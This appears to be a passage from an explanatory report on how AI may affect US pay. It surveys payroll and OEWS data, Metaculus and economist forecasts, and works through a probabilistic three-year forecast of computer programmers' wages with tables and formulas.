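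AI still explains some details better than the alternatives do. In the ADP data, employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. A rise of one standard deviation in this kind of use accompanies a fall of about 10 percent in employment at ages 22 to 25. Using Claude to help with work shows no similar relationship. The employment gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked. Exposed occupations had gained jobs during the pandemic, but their relative employment was back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal.

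This evidence is about jobs. Inflation could also have lowered the relative pay of exposed occupations, but only if raises there lagged further behind prices than raises elsewhere. That could have happened after the pandemic, when employers competed hardest for low-paid workers. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that such changes may have affected their result.

### How small an effect the data could reveal

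Pay changes for many reasons, and these changes can hide an effect of AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the standard deviation of real pay changes across Edlich and Slok's 321 occupations was 6.06 percentage points. A simple comparison of exposed occupations with the rest can reliably detect a difference of about:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(1 / exposed occupations + 1 / other occupations)

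The factor of 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. The last column assumes that pay changes in different years are independent, so the standard deviation rises to 7.4 points over three years.

| Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Detectable over two years | Detectable over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 17 points | 21 points |
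| 11 | 310 | 5.2 points | 6.4 points |
| 35 | 286 | 3.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 160 | 161 | 1.9 points | 2.3 points |

With 11 exposed occupations, a real fall of 3 percent would usually go undetected. Including more occupations makes the comparison more precise, but it also adds occupations that AI affects less, which probably shrinks the average effect. A few extreme changes, such as a 52 percent fall in radio announcers' pay, inflate the standard deviation. Methods that give such cases less weight could detect somewhat smaller effects.

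It is hard to tell from pay data why a single occupation's pay changed. Between 2022 and 2024, the change in programmers' real pay was 6.5 percentage points lower than the average occupation's. That gap is about one standard deviation, so it would be ordinary even without AI.

The delay in OEWS makes detection even harder. If relative pay in exposed occupations had fallen steadily by 5 percent between November 2022 and May 2025, the six rounds behind the May 2025 figures would show an average fall of only 2.5 percent. Relative pay would have to fall by almost 13 percent to produce a measured fall of 6.4 percent, the detection threshold for 11 occupations over three years.

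Like OEWS, the main payroll study would not show a fall in freelancers' rates, because it covers only full-time employees. Comparisons between occupations also miss anything that lowers pay equally in all of them. David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management, quoted by Gizmodo, believes that fear of AI is discouraging workers from asking for raises. If that fear is as common among nurses as among programmers, it could slow wage growth throughout the economy without changing either occupation's relative pay.

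Payroll records can show a change in salaries much sooner than OEWS, and so far they make a large fall in base pay unlikely. Total pay could still have fallen by a few percent, especially through bonuses. The May 2026 OEWS figures, which should come out in 2027, will be the first based entirely on survey rounds from after ChatGPT's release.

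## What economists and forecasting crowds predict now

The pay data since 2023 are too ambiguous to extrapolate, so anyone forecasting pay for 2029 or 2030 has to rely heavily on judgment. Metaculus collects such judgments from the public, and a group of researchers has collected them from economists and other experts. In both groups, the typical forecaster expects the share of people in work to fall a little and real incomes to rise.

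### How Metaculus produces its forecasts

Anyone can register and make forecasts on the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub. Each forecaster enters a probability distribution for a question, such as how much software developers' pay will change by 2030. Metaculus combines the answers with a recency-weighted median, which gives newer forecasts more weight and limits the influence of extreme ones. Forecasters stake no money but compete for prizes and places on accuracy leaderboards.

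Five professional forecasters also take part and must explain their reasoning. Metaculus recruits its professionals from the forecasters with the best scores and requires them to have forecast at least 75 questions with known outcomes. As of December 5, 2026, only 28 people had forecast developers' pay in 2030.

The questions about occupations will resolve on OEWS figures, which are slow to reflect changes in pay. Metaculus' *Percent change of the real hourly median wage of US employees* lists this delay as one reason to expect a higher figure for 2030.

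### Fewer jobs but higher pay

The crowd's median forecast is that US employment will be 0.9 percent lower in 2030 than in 2025, and 2.2 percent lower in 2035. But BLS projects that employment will grow over the decade. The middle half of the crowd's distribution for 2035 runs from a fall of 11.3 percent to a rise of 4.5 percent, which implies about a 40 percent chance that employment will grow.

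Metaculus also asks about pay in five occupations or groups of occupations. The table shows the Metaculus figures for 2030, as changes from 2025.

| Occupation | Jobs, median forecast | Real hourly pay, median forecast | Middle half of the pay forecast | Approximate chance that pay falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | −0.9% | +1.5% | −3.1% to +6.9% | 41% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | +3.9% | −1.9% to +14.5% | 33% |
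| Financial specialists | −3.3% | +4.4% | −1.1% to +13.1% | 30% |
| Services sales representatives | −2.3% | +2.8% | −2.3% to +9.0% | 36% |
| Designers | −4.9% | +3.0% | −3.1% to +10.9% | 37% |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +5.8% | +0.4% to +13.1% | 23% |

The last column assumes that the lower half of each forecast follows a bell curve. For developers, the 25th percentile is 5.9 percentage points below the median, which implies a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. The median is a 3.9 percent rise in pay, so the chance that pay falls at all is about 33 percent, and the chance that it falls by more than 10 percent is about 5 percent.

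The middle half is a narrow range to plan around, because the crowd gives the outcome a 50 percent chance of falling outside it. Under the same assumption for the upper half, an 80 percent interval for developers runs from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 24 percent.

Metaculus specifies real pay in its question about all employees. The titles of the occupation questions don't mention inflation, but the forecasts make sense only as real pay. If they were nominal, a rise of 3.9 percent over five years would be less than 1 percent a year, and even the nurses' figure would mean a large real pay cut.

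Metaculus has no separate question about computer programmers and none about pay before 2030. Its forecasts for May 2030, about three and a half years away, are the closest available to the three-year horizon.

The forecasters disagree more about developers' pay than about most of the hub's questions. Metaculus measures disagreement by how far the average forecaster's distribution is from the combined one, as a percentage of the range of possible answers. That distance is 9.6 percent for developers' pay in 2030, compared with 5.5 percent for a typical question on the hub. The range for developers' pay is about 60 percentage points, so the distance is almost 6 points, more than the forecast rise in pay.

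The median forecasts for 2035 are that hourly pay for all employees will rise 3 percent and that the average workweek will shrink from about 38 hours to 36.5. Together, they imply that weekly pay would fall about 1 percent.

### Whether the forecasts fit together

The supply and demand formula helps show what would have to happen for developers to lose jobs and gain pay. Relative to all employees, the median forecasts imply that developers' employment falls 5.8 percent by 2030 and their pay rises 2.4 percent. If the demand elasticity is 1 and the supply elasticity is 2, as in the earlier examples:

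demand shift = −5.8 + 1 × 2.4 = −3.4 percent

supply shift = −5.8 − 2 × 2.4 = −10.6 percent

The number of people willing to work as developers at a given wage would therefore have to fall about three times as much as demand. But the same crowd expects the number of science, technology, engineering and mathematics degrees to be almost unchanged by 2029–30, although the number of computing degrees could still fall. Metaculus' *Percent change of the hourly median wage of US software developers* lists limits on H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers, as another reason for higher pay.

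A change in the mix of workers could also raise the median wage without raising anyone's pay. Metaculus' *Percent change of the hourly median wage of US financial specialists* lists the automation of lower-paid roles first among the reasons for a higher median. Forecasters are unsure which kinds of designer AI will displace, and they think having fewer graphic designers could lower the median for designers.

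The forecasts for jobs and pay may also be inconsistent with each other. People answer the two questions separately, and 45 people forecast developers' employment in 2030 while 28 forecast their pay, so the two medians don't necessarily describe one plausible future.

In the first round, Metaculus reported that employment in the most vulnerable occupations was expected to fall 17.2 percent by 2035, based on the average of the three occupations with the worst forecasts. The same calculation now gives a fall of 9.6 percent. The professionals also disagreed. Ľuboš Saloky forecast a fall of roughly 11 percent in total employment by 2035, while Patrick Molgaard argued that displacement could be slow, because the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve even after their work was effectively obsolete.

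Metaculus also asks what will happen to employment if AI stops improving on benchmarks, to find out how much of the expected job loss depends on AI. In that case, the median forecast for 2035 is a 0.7 percent rise in employment instead of a 2.2 percent fall. Metaculus does not ask a similar question about pay.

The difference of about 3 points does not isolate AI's effect. The writer Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a condition can come true for reasons that also affect the outcome. For example, AI might stop improving because a financial crisis ended investment in it, and the crisis would itself put people out of work.

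### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it, although the pay was $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

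Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, then forecast the economy in each. An ability counted only if AI could match people's cost and reliability, but employers didn't have to be using it. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and their median forecasts for 2030.

| Scenario | Freelance software work AI can do | Probability | Median real household income | Labor's share of output |
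|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% | $83,046 | 55.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all of the jobs that take five days | 47.4% | $85,000 | 54.0% |
| Rapid | All of it, better than freelance engineers | 14.0% | $87,000 | 52.0% |
| Overall forecast | | | $83,967 | 54.3% |

In the rapid scenario, AI also outperforms people at most other cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of paralegals and customer service agents. Superforecasters gave this scenario a probability of 12.6 percent, and the public gave it 18.1 percent.

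The median economist expects the economy to grow 2.5 percent a year through 2029, or 3.3 percent in the rapid scenario. The typical economist's 10th to 90th percentile range for the rapid scenario is 1.2 to 5.5 percent.

The share of adults working or looking for work was 62.6 percent in early 2025. The median economist expects it to be 61.0 percent in 2030, or 59.3 percent in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' distributions, so the range reflects both disagreement among economists and each one's uncertainty. The pooled 10th to 90th percentile range for 2030 is 56.9 to 65.2 percent overall and 53.1 to 64.4 percent in the rapid scenario. For 2050, the range in the rapid scenario is 44.8 to 64.7 percent, with a median of 55.0 percent.

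The main results include no forecast of wages. Household income is the nearest measure, but it also depends on investments, government payments and how many people in the household work. The other forecasts can be combined into a rough estimate of average pay:

average pay per worker = output × labor's share / number of people employed

In the rapid scenario, faster growth makes output in 2030 about 4 percent higher than in the overall forecast. Labor's share and the number of people employed are each about 4 percent lower. Average pay per worker is therefore about 3.5 percent higher, even though AI can do all freelance software work. A few very high earners could raise this average, and the estimate combines medians from separate questions.

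The AI experts' median forecast of household income in 2050 is $95,000 even in the rapid scenario, well above the $80,610 of 2023. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the wage collapse in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, unless other income replaces wages. Some participants thought rapid progress would make a universal basic income inevitable.

The survey's most occupation-specific questions were about the number of jobs. Each participant saw 10 of 43 broad groups of occupations and predicted which would grow by 2030. Economists were most optimistic about care workers, health professionals and other personal services, and most pessimistic about clerks and machine operators. Their answers showed no relationship with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Roughly 16 economists judged each group, so a weak relationship could easily have gone undetected, but they clearly were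 not just predicting job losses wherever exposure was high.

Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement among economists was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that economists disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

In the forecasts for 2030, a quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Moving 13.3 points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one lowers expected labor force participation by only about 0.3 percentage points, because the median participation forecasts for the two scenarios are 2.2 points apart. By comparison, the range of participation forecasts within the rapid scenario is more than 11 points wide.

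### A panel that expects some workers to lose

The University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of US economists about AI's effect on earnings in May 2026. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that more than half agreed that AI would hurt the earnings potential of "substantial numbers of high-skilled workers" in advanced countries over ten years, while 36 percent were uncertain and 13 percent disagreed. Almost two-thirds were uncertain whether AI would raise unemployment substantially. The results give more weight to economists who were more confident in their answers.

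This is consistent with the forecasts of rising median pay, because many people can lose while the median worker gains. The question doesn't specify an occupation or the size of the loss. In comments published by the Clark Center, Judith Chevalier of Yale agreed with the statement but added that it was "tricky to tell WHICH workers".

Iván Werning of MIT reasoned that AI resembles an increase in the supply of high-skilled labor, which would normally lower pay. He had little confidence in this guess, because AI might also increase demand. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago thought pay could fall in theory but saw no sign of this in the early research.

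### The case for giving no forecast

"Uncertain" may be the most honest forecast of AI's effect on pay. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic argue that past attempts to predict changes in the labor market give "reason for humility". A well-known study classified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but most of them still had healthy employment growth a decade later. Economists still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots and trade with China eliminated, so they have little reason to trust a precise forecast of AI's effects.

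Massenkoff and McCrory therefore plan to monitor the labor market instead of predicting it, by updating their exposure measure and checking regularly for rising unemployment in exposed occupations. Monitoring avoids encouraging people to act on a bad forecast. A student who gives up computing because of a confident forecast of lower pay can't easily reverse that choice if the forecast is wrong.

But monitoring comes too late for some decisions. A student choosing a degree now will look for work around 2030. Without a forecast, the student will probably compare today's salaries, which amounts to forecasting, without a range, that relative pay will not change.

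A company that employs 100 software developers at the current mean wage spends about $14.8 million a year on their salaries. If their pay follows the Metaculus forecast, the middle half of the range for 2030 is $14.5 million to $17.0 million in today's prices. When setting its budget, the company could use that range to decide how much to hold in reserve, even if it doubts the median.

A wide range can express as much doubt as the word "uncertain", and people can later check it. An economist who thinks a fall in pay is 30 percent likely and another who thinks it is 60 percent likely could both answer "uncertain", so nobody could tell from their answers which was better calibrated.

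There is good reason to publish probabilities, but not every forecast is useful. The median forecasts on Metaculus are that by 2035 real pay will rise 9.7 percent for software developers and 10.8 percent for nurses. A student choosing between the two occupations would learn almost nothing from that difference. The employment forecasts, a fall of 10.4 percent for developers and a rise of 11.8 percent for nurses, would matter much more to the choice.

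### What is known about accuracy

Nobody can yet check the pay forecasts on Metaculus, because the earliest are for 2030 and BLS will probably not publish that year's figures until 2031. The first employment questions, for 2027, should be settled in 2028. Metaculus has a good record overall, but mostly on shorter-range questions.

Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked now, and many were much too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 23 percent on a difficult programming benchmark by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but it reached 53 percent a year early.

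AI's progress in mathematics surprised forecasters even more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Earlier that summer, Alexander reports, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance that AI would solve one in 2026 at 5 percent.

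AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. They could cheaply produce a pay forecast for every occupation in OEWS, including programmers. But they have underestimated AI progress, and when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. Their success on traditional questions is therefore weak evidence that they could forecast how AI will affect pay.

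Forecasters who underestimated AI have not so far made similar errors about the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI can pass a test years before employers reorganize work around it. Even then, pay depends on demand for the product, the supply of workers and the expertise that the remaining tasks require.

Correcting the error could even raise a forecast of incomes. Suppose the economists should have given the rapid scenario a probability of 50 percent instead of 14 percent, and the other two scenarios proportionally less. If we treat their median forecasts for each scenario as averages, expected household income in 2030 rises by about 1.2 percent and expected labor force participation falls by about 0.7 percentage points. The benchmark results would imply lower incomes only if faster AI progress reduced incomes, which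 most of these economists do not expect.

The economists could be wrong about that effect too, and they have little history to draw on when forecasting the effects of AI as capable as in the rapid scenario. Such an error is also more likely to matter for a single occupation than for household income. If AI became reliable enough to replace programmers without anyone checking its work, national income could rise while programmers' pay fell. Forecasters who thought this very unlikely before 2030 would have set their range for programmers' pay too narrow, particularly at the lower end.

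## How wide a three-year pay forecast should be: a worked example

Computer programmers' median pay was $100,390 in May 2025, the latest date for which OEWS has figures. A three-year forecast from then gives a range for how far the median will have moved by May 2028. By December 2026, half of the three years has already passed, but a forecaster has to treat those months as unknown too because there are no OEWS figures for them yet.

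The forecast is easiest to build for relative pay, because inflation and general wage growth cancel out. It needs seven inputs, only one of which directly measures programmers' pay.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' median pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | Measured |
| Ordinary spread of relative pay changes over three years | 5.2 points | Calculated from measured five-year changes, assuming that years are independent |
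| AI's effect on relative pay | −3% | Assumed |
| Uncertainty about AI's effect | 4 points | Assumed |
| Wage growth across the economy | 3.1% a year | Measured for the year to September 2026, assumed for the rest |
| Inflation | 3.7%, then 2.4% and 2.3% | First year calculated from measured data, the others an official forecast |
| Uncertainty about real pay across the economy | 3 points | Assumed, guided by past forecast errors |

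The spread and the two uncertainties are standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them are within one standard deviation of the central forecast, and 80 percent are within 1.28.

### How much pay varies without AI

Pay in one occupation drifts away from pay in others for many reasons, such as a shortage of recruits or a change in the minimum wage. OEWS tables list each year's pay and leave users to calculate how widely three-year changes vary. The five-year changes that Broady and colleagues list for high-risk occupations give a rough figure. Without the occupation of models, their standard deviation is 6.7 points. If changes in different years are independent, the spread grows with the square root of time:

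three-year spread = 6.7 × √(3 / 5) = 5.2 points

This is rough, partly because the list has only 35 occupations and the period includes the pandemic. If each occupation's pay had instead drifted steadily in one direction, the three-year spread would be 6.7 × 3 / 5, or 4.0 points. If the differences came entirely from survey errors in the first and last years, the spread would be 6.7 points over any period. The changes are also measured in points of 2019 pay. As a percentage of 2024 pay, which is higher, they are smaller, and the three-year spread falls to about 4.2.

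Other data give estimates above and below 5.2 percent. WageDex's *Which jobs' pay rose and fell most, 2019 to 2025* covers 749 occupations, with six-year changes in median pay ranging from −23.5 to +108.8 percent. The middle change was +24.5 percent, and the 25th-largest was +44.8 percent. On a bell curve, the top 25 of 749 begin 1.83 standard deviations above the middle. That puts the six-year standard deviation at about 8.2 percent, which implies 5.8 percent over three years. But many of the 25 are low-paid service jobs, such as waiting tables and tending bar, in which pay rose unusually fast after the pandemic.

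One-year changes suggest less variation. WageDex's *Which US Occupations Had the Biggest Wage Changes in 2025?* reports that median pay rose 2.9 percent in the middle occupation between May 2024 and May 2025, and that it fell in 76 of the 808 occupations. If the changes follow a bell curve, that share of falls implies a standard deviation of 2.2 points, or 3.8 over three years. That estimate is probably too low, because successive OEWS estimates share four of their six survey rounds. At the high end, the two-year changes that Edlich and Slok list imply 7.4 points over three years.

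These figures come from published estimates, so they already include sampling error, and adding it again would make the range too wide. With no effect from AI, the base rate for an occupation losing 10 percent or more of its relative pay in three years is about 3 percent if the spread is 5.2 points and about 9 percent if it is 7.4 points.

The forecast could also start from programmers' own record. According to WageDex's *Computer Programmers Salary*, OEWS counted 199,540 programmers in May 2019, so the occupation lost 54 percent of its jobs in six years. Their relative pay fell about 7 percent over the same period, or 3.5 percent every three years. Their nominal pay rose 13.0 percent from 2019 to 2022 but only 2.6 percent from 2022 to 2025.

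### Adding an effect of AI

The simplest forecast assumes that, without AI, programmers' pay would have kept pace with other pay, and that AI lowers it by 3 percent. That figure is close to the 3.5 percent fall in the earlier worked example of exposure, and to the lower reading of Edlich and Slok's estimate. No study has established that AI lowers programmers' pay by this amount.

The 3 percent refers to the published figure. Because of the delay in OEWS, an effect that began in May 2025 and grew steadily would have to reach about 5 percent by May 2028 to show up as 3 percent.

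The chance of any given outcome comes from how far it is from the central forecast:

distance = (outcome − central forecast) / standard deviation

For no change in relative pay, the distance is (0 + 3) / 5.2, or 0.58. About 72 percent of a bell curve is below that point, so there is a 72 percent chance that relative pay will fall. For a fall of 10 percent, the distance is (−10 + 3) / 5.2, or −1.35, and about 9 percent of the curve is below it.

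That calculation treats AI's effect as known. Suppose instead that it has a standard deviation of 4 points. There is then about a 23 percent chance that AI raises programmers' relative pay and a 4 percent chance that it lowers it by 10 percent or more. Both outcomes are plausible, since the earlier calculations from exposure gave anything from a fall of almost 13 percent to a slight rise. If this uncertainty is independent of the ordinary spread, the two combine as follows:

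total standard deviation = √(5.2² + 4²) = 6.6 points

| Assumption about AI | Central forecast | 80% interval | Chance of any fall | Chance of a fall of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | −6.7% to +6.7% | 50% | 3% |
| Exactly −3% | −3% | −9.7% to +3.7% | 72% | 9% |
| −3%, standard deviation of 4 points | −3% | −11.4% to +5.4% | 68% | 14% |

Including uncertainty about AI in the forecast slightly lowers the estimated chance that pay will fall, but makes the estimated chance of a large fall much higher. A forecaster who reports only the chance of a fall would hide most of this difference.

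The interval in the last row is almost 17 points wide, while the central forecast is only 3 points from zero. To be 90 percent sure that relative pay will fall, a forecaster would have to expect AI to lower it by about 8.4 percent. Even a forecaster who knew AI's effect exactly could be that sure only if the effect were a fall of at least 6.7 percent.

### From relative pay to real pay

A forecast of real pay also needs figures for wage growth and inflation:

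change in real pay = change in relative pay + wage growth across the economy − inflation

BLS's *Employment Cost Index* (2026) shows that private-sector wages rose 3.1 percent in the year to September 2026 but fell 0.6 percent after inflation. Consumer prices therefore rose about 3.7 percent (1.031 / 0.994 = 1.037). Benefit costs rose 3.9 percent, so a forecast of total compensation would start from a higher growth rate than a forecast of wages.

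For later years, the forecaster can borrow an inflation forecast from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress. In February, CBO (2026) expected consumer prices to rise 2.4 percent in 2027 and 2.3 percent in 2028. If wages keep growing 3.1 percent a year, and the three years consist of one like the latest and two like CBO's forecast, average real pay rises by 0.9 percent:

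1.031³ / (1.037 × 1.024 × 1.023) = 1.009

The central forecast is then that programmers' real pay will fall 2.1 percent. The years in this calculation don't match the May survey dates exactly, but the resulting error is small compared with the possible error in the inflation forecast.

Such forecasts can go wrong quickly, as they did for inflation in 2026. CBO expected the price index for personal consumption, a broader measure than consumer prices, to rise 2.7 percent during the year. Reuters' *Slower wage growth curbs US labor costs in third quarter* (2026) reports that it rose 3.6 percent in the year to September. Private forecasters also missed the rise. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) shows that they expected consumer price inflation of 2.6 percent for the year. Its *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026),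 published three months later, shows that they raised their forecast for the second quarter from an annual rate of 2.7 percent to 6.0 percent.

Reuters attributes the inflation mostly to the war with Iran, which raised energy and fertilizer prices, and partly to the boom in AI investment. AI could therefore lower programmers' real pay by raising prices, even if it had no effect on their relative pay.

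CBO regularly compares its forecasts since 1976 with what happened. It summarizes the misses by their root mean square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight. For consumer price inflation, CBO (2023) reports an error of 1.1 percentage points a year in two-year forecasts and 0.6 in five-year forecasts. The yearly error is smaller over five years because high and low years partly offset each other. The error in the price level still grows, from about 2.2 percent after two years to 3.0 percent after five. For three years, about 2.5 percent is a reasonable guess.

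The errors for wages and salaries are larger, at 1.8 and 1.7 points a year. These forecasts cover the total that all employers pay, so they can be wrong about the number of workers as well as pay per worker. They have also been too high on average, by 0.3 points a year over two years and 0.9 over five, partly because forecasters did not foresee a long decline in labor's share of the economy. A forecaster who expects AI to reduce that share further should be wary of official forecasts of wage growth.

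Consulting more forecasters would not help much. CBO found that the administration and the private forecasters in the monthly Blue Chip survey made errors similar to its own at about the same times, because they all missed the same recessions and changes in oil prices.

None of these figures measures the error in a forecast of real pay per worker, so the 3 points in the example are a judgment. If inflation were the only source of error, 2.5 points would be enough. If the errors for total wages applied in full and were independent of those for inflation, nearly 6 would be needed. The two errors often offset each other because employers tend to give larger raises when prices rise quickly, though they did not do so in the year to September 2026.

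| Measure of programmers' pay | Central forecast | 80% interval | Chance of any fall | Chance of a fall of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | −3.0% | −11.4% to +5.4% | 68% | 14% |
| Real | −2.1% | −11.3% to +7.1% | 61% | 14% |
| Nominal | +6.3% | −2.9% to +15.5% | 19% | 1% |

Using 6 points instead of 3 would lower the chance of a fall in real pay only from 61 to about 59 percent, but would extend the interval by about 2 points at each end.

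The nominal forecast uses the same 3 points for uncertainty about wage growth. It puts median pay at about $106,700 in May 2028, with an 80 percent interval from about $97,500 to $116,000. Given the same beliefs about AI, programmers' pay is therefore likely to fall in relative terms but unlikely to fall in dollars.

### Longer horizons and larger effects

The ordinary spread grows with the square root of time, because good and bad years partly cancel out. The other main source of uncertainty, error about AI's effect, may grow faster, in proportion to time, because a forecaster who is wrong about the yearly effect will probably be wrong in the same direction every year.

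The next table assumes that AI's effect grows steadily, at either 1 or 2 percent a year. Uncertainty about the effect also grows steadily, from 4 points after three years to 13.3 after ten. Adding percentages becomes inaccurate for changes this large, so the ten-year figures are approximate.

| Years ahead | AI's total effect | 80% interval for relative pay | Chance of any fall | Chance of a fall of 10% or more |
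|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3% | −11% to +5% | 68% | 14% |
| 5 | −5% | −17% to +7% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 | −10% | −31% to +11% | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | −6% | −14% to +2% | 82% | 27% |
| 5 | −10% | −22% to +2% | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | −20% | −41% to +1% | 89% | 73% |

With the smaller effect, extending the forecast from three years to ten barely changes the chance that pay falls, because the uncertainty grows almost as fast as the expected loss. However, the chance of a large fall more than triples.

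The delay in the data also lengthens the forecast period. A forecast of programmers' relative pay three years from now, in late 2029, has to cover about four and a half years of change from the May 2025 figure. With the smaller effect, the 80 percent interval then runs from a fall of about 16 percent to a rise of about 7 percent.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much the three-year forecast depends on each.

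| Change to the forecast of relative pay | Chance of any fall | Chance of a fall of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 14% |
| Ordinary spread of 3.8 points | 71% | 10% |
| Ordinary spread of 7.4 points | 64% | 20% |
| AI uncertainty of 2 points | 70% | 10% |
| AI uncertainty of 8 points | 62% | 23% |
| Average AI effect of zero | 50% | 6% |
| Average AI effect of −10% | 94% | 50% |

The average effect of AI is by far the most important input, and it has the least evidence behind it. The median forecasts on Metaculus imply that software developers' relative pay will rise 2.4 percent by 2030. Using that figure for programmers instead of the assumed 3 percent fall would make the chance of a fall 36 percent.

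The forecast also depends on how pay would have changed without any further effect from AI. If programmers' relative pay would have kept falling 3.5 percent every three years, the central forecast becomes a fall of 6.5 percent, the chance of any fall rises to 84 percent, and the chance of a fall of 10 percent or more rises to 30 percent. But some of the earlier decline may have been an early effect of AI, in which case this forecast counts AI's effect twice. Some of it may also have come from employers reclassifying their best-paid programmers as developers, which could stop or speed up.

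Over three years, the ordinary spread widens the interval more than uncertainty about AI does, accounting for 63 percent of the total variance (27 / 43). The two contributions become equal after about five years, and by ten years uncertainty about AI accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Better research on AI would therefore narrow a ten-year forecast more than a three-year one.

### Errors that exposed occupations share

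Averaging over many exposed occupations reduces the ordinary spread, because an unexpected shortage of paralegals has little to do with pay for data entry keyers. But an error about how quickly AI improves, or how soon employers adopt it, affects the forecasts for all of them together, so averaging doesn't remove it.

Suppose a forecaster makes the same forecast for 11 exposed occupations, with an average AI effect of −3 percent. If the error about AI is the same in all of them, the standard deviation of their average pay change is:

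√(5.2² / 11 + 4²) = 4.3 points

The chance that their average relative pay falls is then 76 percent. If the forecaster wrongly treated all the errors as independent, the standard deviation would be only 2.0 points and the chance would seem to be 94 percent. Adding more occupations, however many, would raise the correct figure to no more than 77 percent.

Shared errors also make it hard to judge the forecaster afterward, because all their forecasts depend on the same judgment about AI's effect. Suppose they make this forecast for 100 occupations, giving each a 68 percent chance of a fall in relative pay. If AI's effect turns out one standard deviation worse than expected, at −7 percent, relative pay will fall in about 91 of them. If the effect turns out one standard deviation better, at +1 percent, relative pay will fall in about 42.

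In reality, the errors would be only partly shared, since AI could help senior accountants and harm customer service representatives. The ordinary spread isn't fully independent across occupations either, because another downturn in the technology industry would lower pay for programmers, software testers and database architects together.

### Why a bell curve may be too narrow

Extreme pay changes are much more common than a bell curve implies. The number of occupations in WageDex's list whose pay fell over one year implies a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. On a bell curve with that standard deviation, the chance of a fall of 6.6 percent or more is about 1 in 120,000, but at least 10 of the 808 occupations, or about 1 in 80, had one.

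Many of these were small occupations with unreliable estimates. The published median for models went from $28,350 in 2019 to $89,990 in 2024, then dropped to $48,470 a year later. Including models in the five-year data from Broady and colleagues would have raised the standard deviation from 6.7 to 18 points. Programmers are a much larger occupation, so sampling error is unlikely to move their median that far. Excluding models is reasonable when forecasting programmers' pay, but it also removes the only extreme change from a short list.

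Employers are reluctant to cut salaries, which makes steep falls in relative pay less likely. If pay elsewhere grows 3.1 percent a year, a complete pay freeze lowers relative pay by 8.8 percent over three years. For programmers' relative pay to fall 10 percent, their median pay would have to fall in dollars, as it did by 1.0 percent between the May 2023 and May 2024 estimates. Still, the bell curve may overstate the chance of a fall slightly larger than a freeze would cause, and understate the chance of a collapse.

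A forecaster can allow for a collapse in pay by adding it as a separate scenario. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of becoming reliable enough to replace programmers without anyone checking its work, and that if it does, their relative pay falls 17 percent in three years, about as fast as hand-loom weavers' weekly pay fell. The original forecast then has a 90 percent chance of applying.

The chance of any fall rises only from 68 to 71 percent, but the chance of a fall of 10 percent or more rises from 14 to 21 percent, and the chance of a fall of 20 percent or more from 0.5 to almost 4 percent. The 80 percent interval now runs from a fall of 14.5 percent to a rise of 5 percent. Both the probability of this scenario and the size of the loss are guesses, but leaving it out amounts to guessing that its probability is close to zero.
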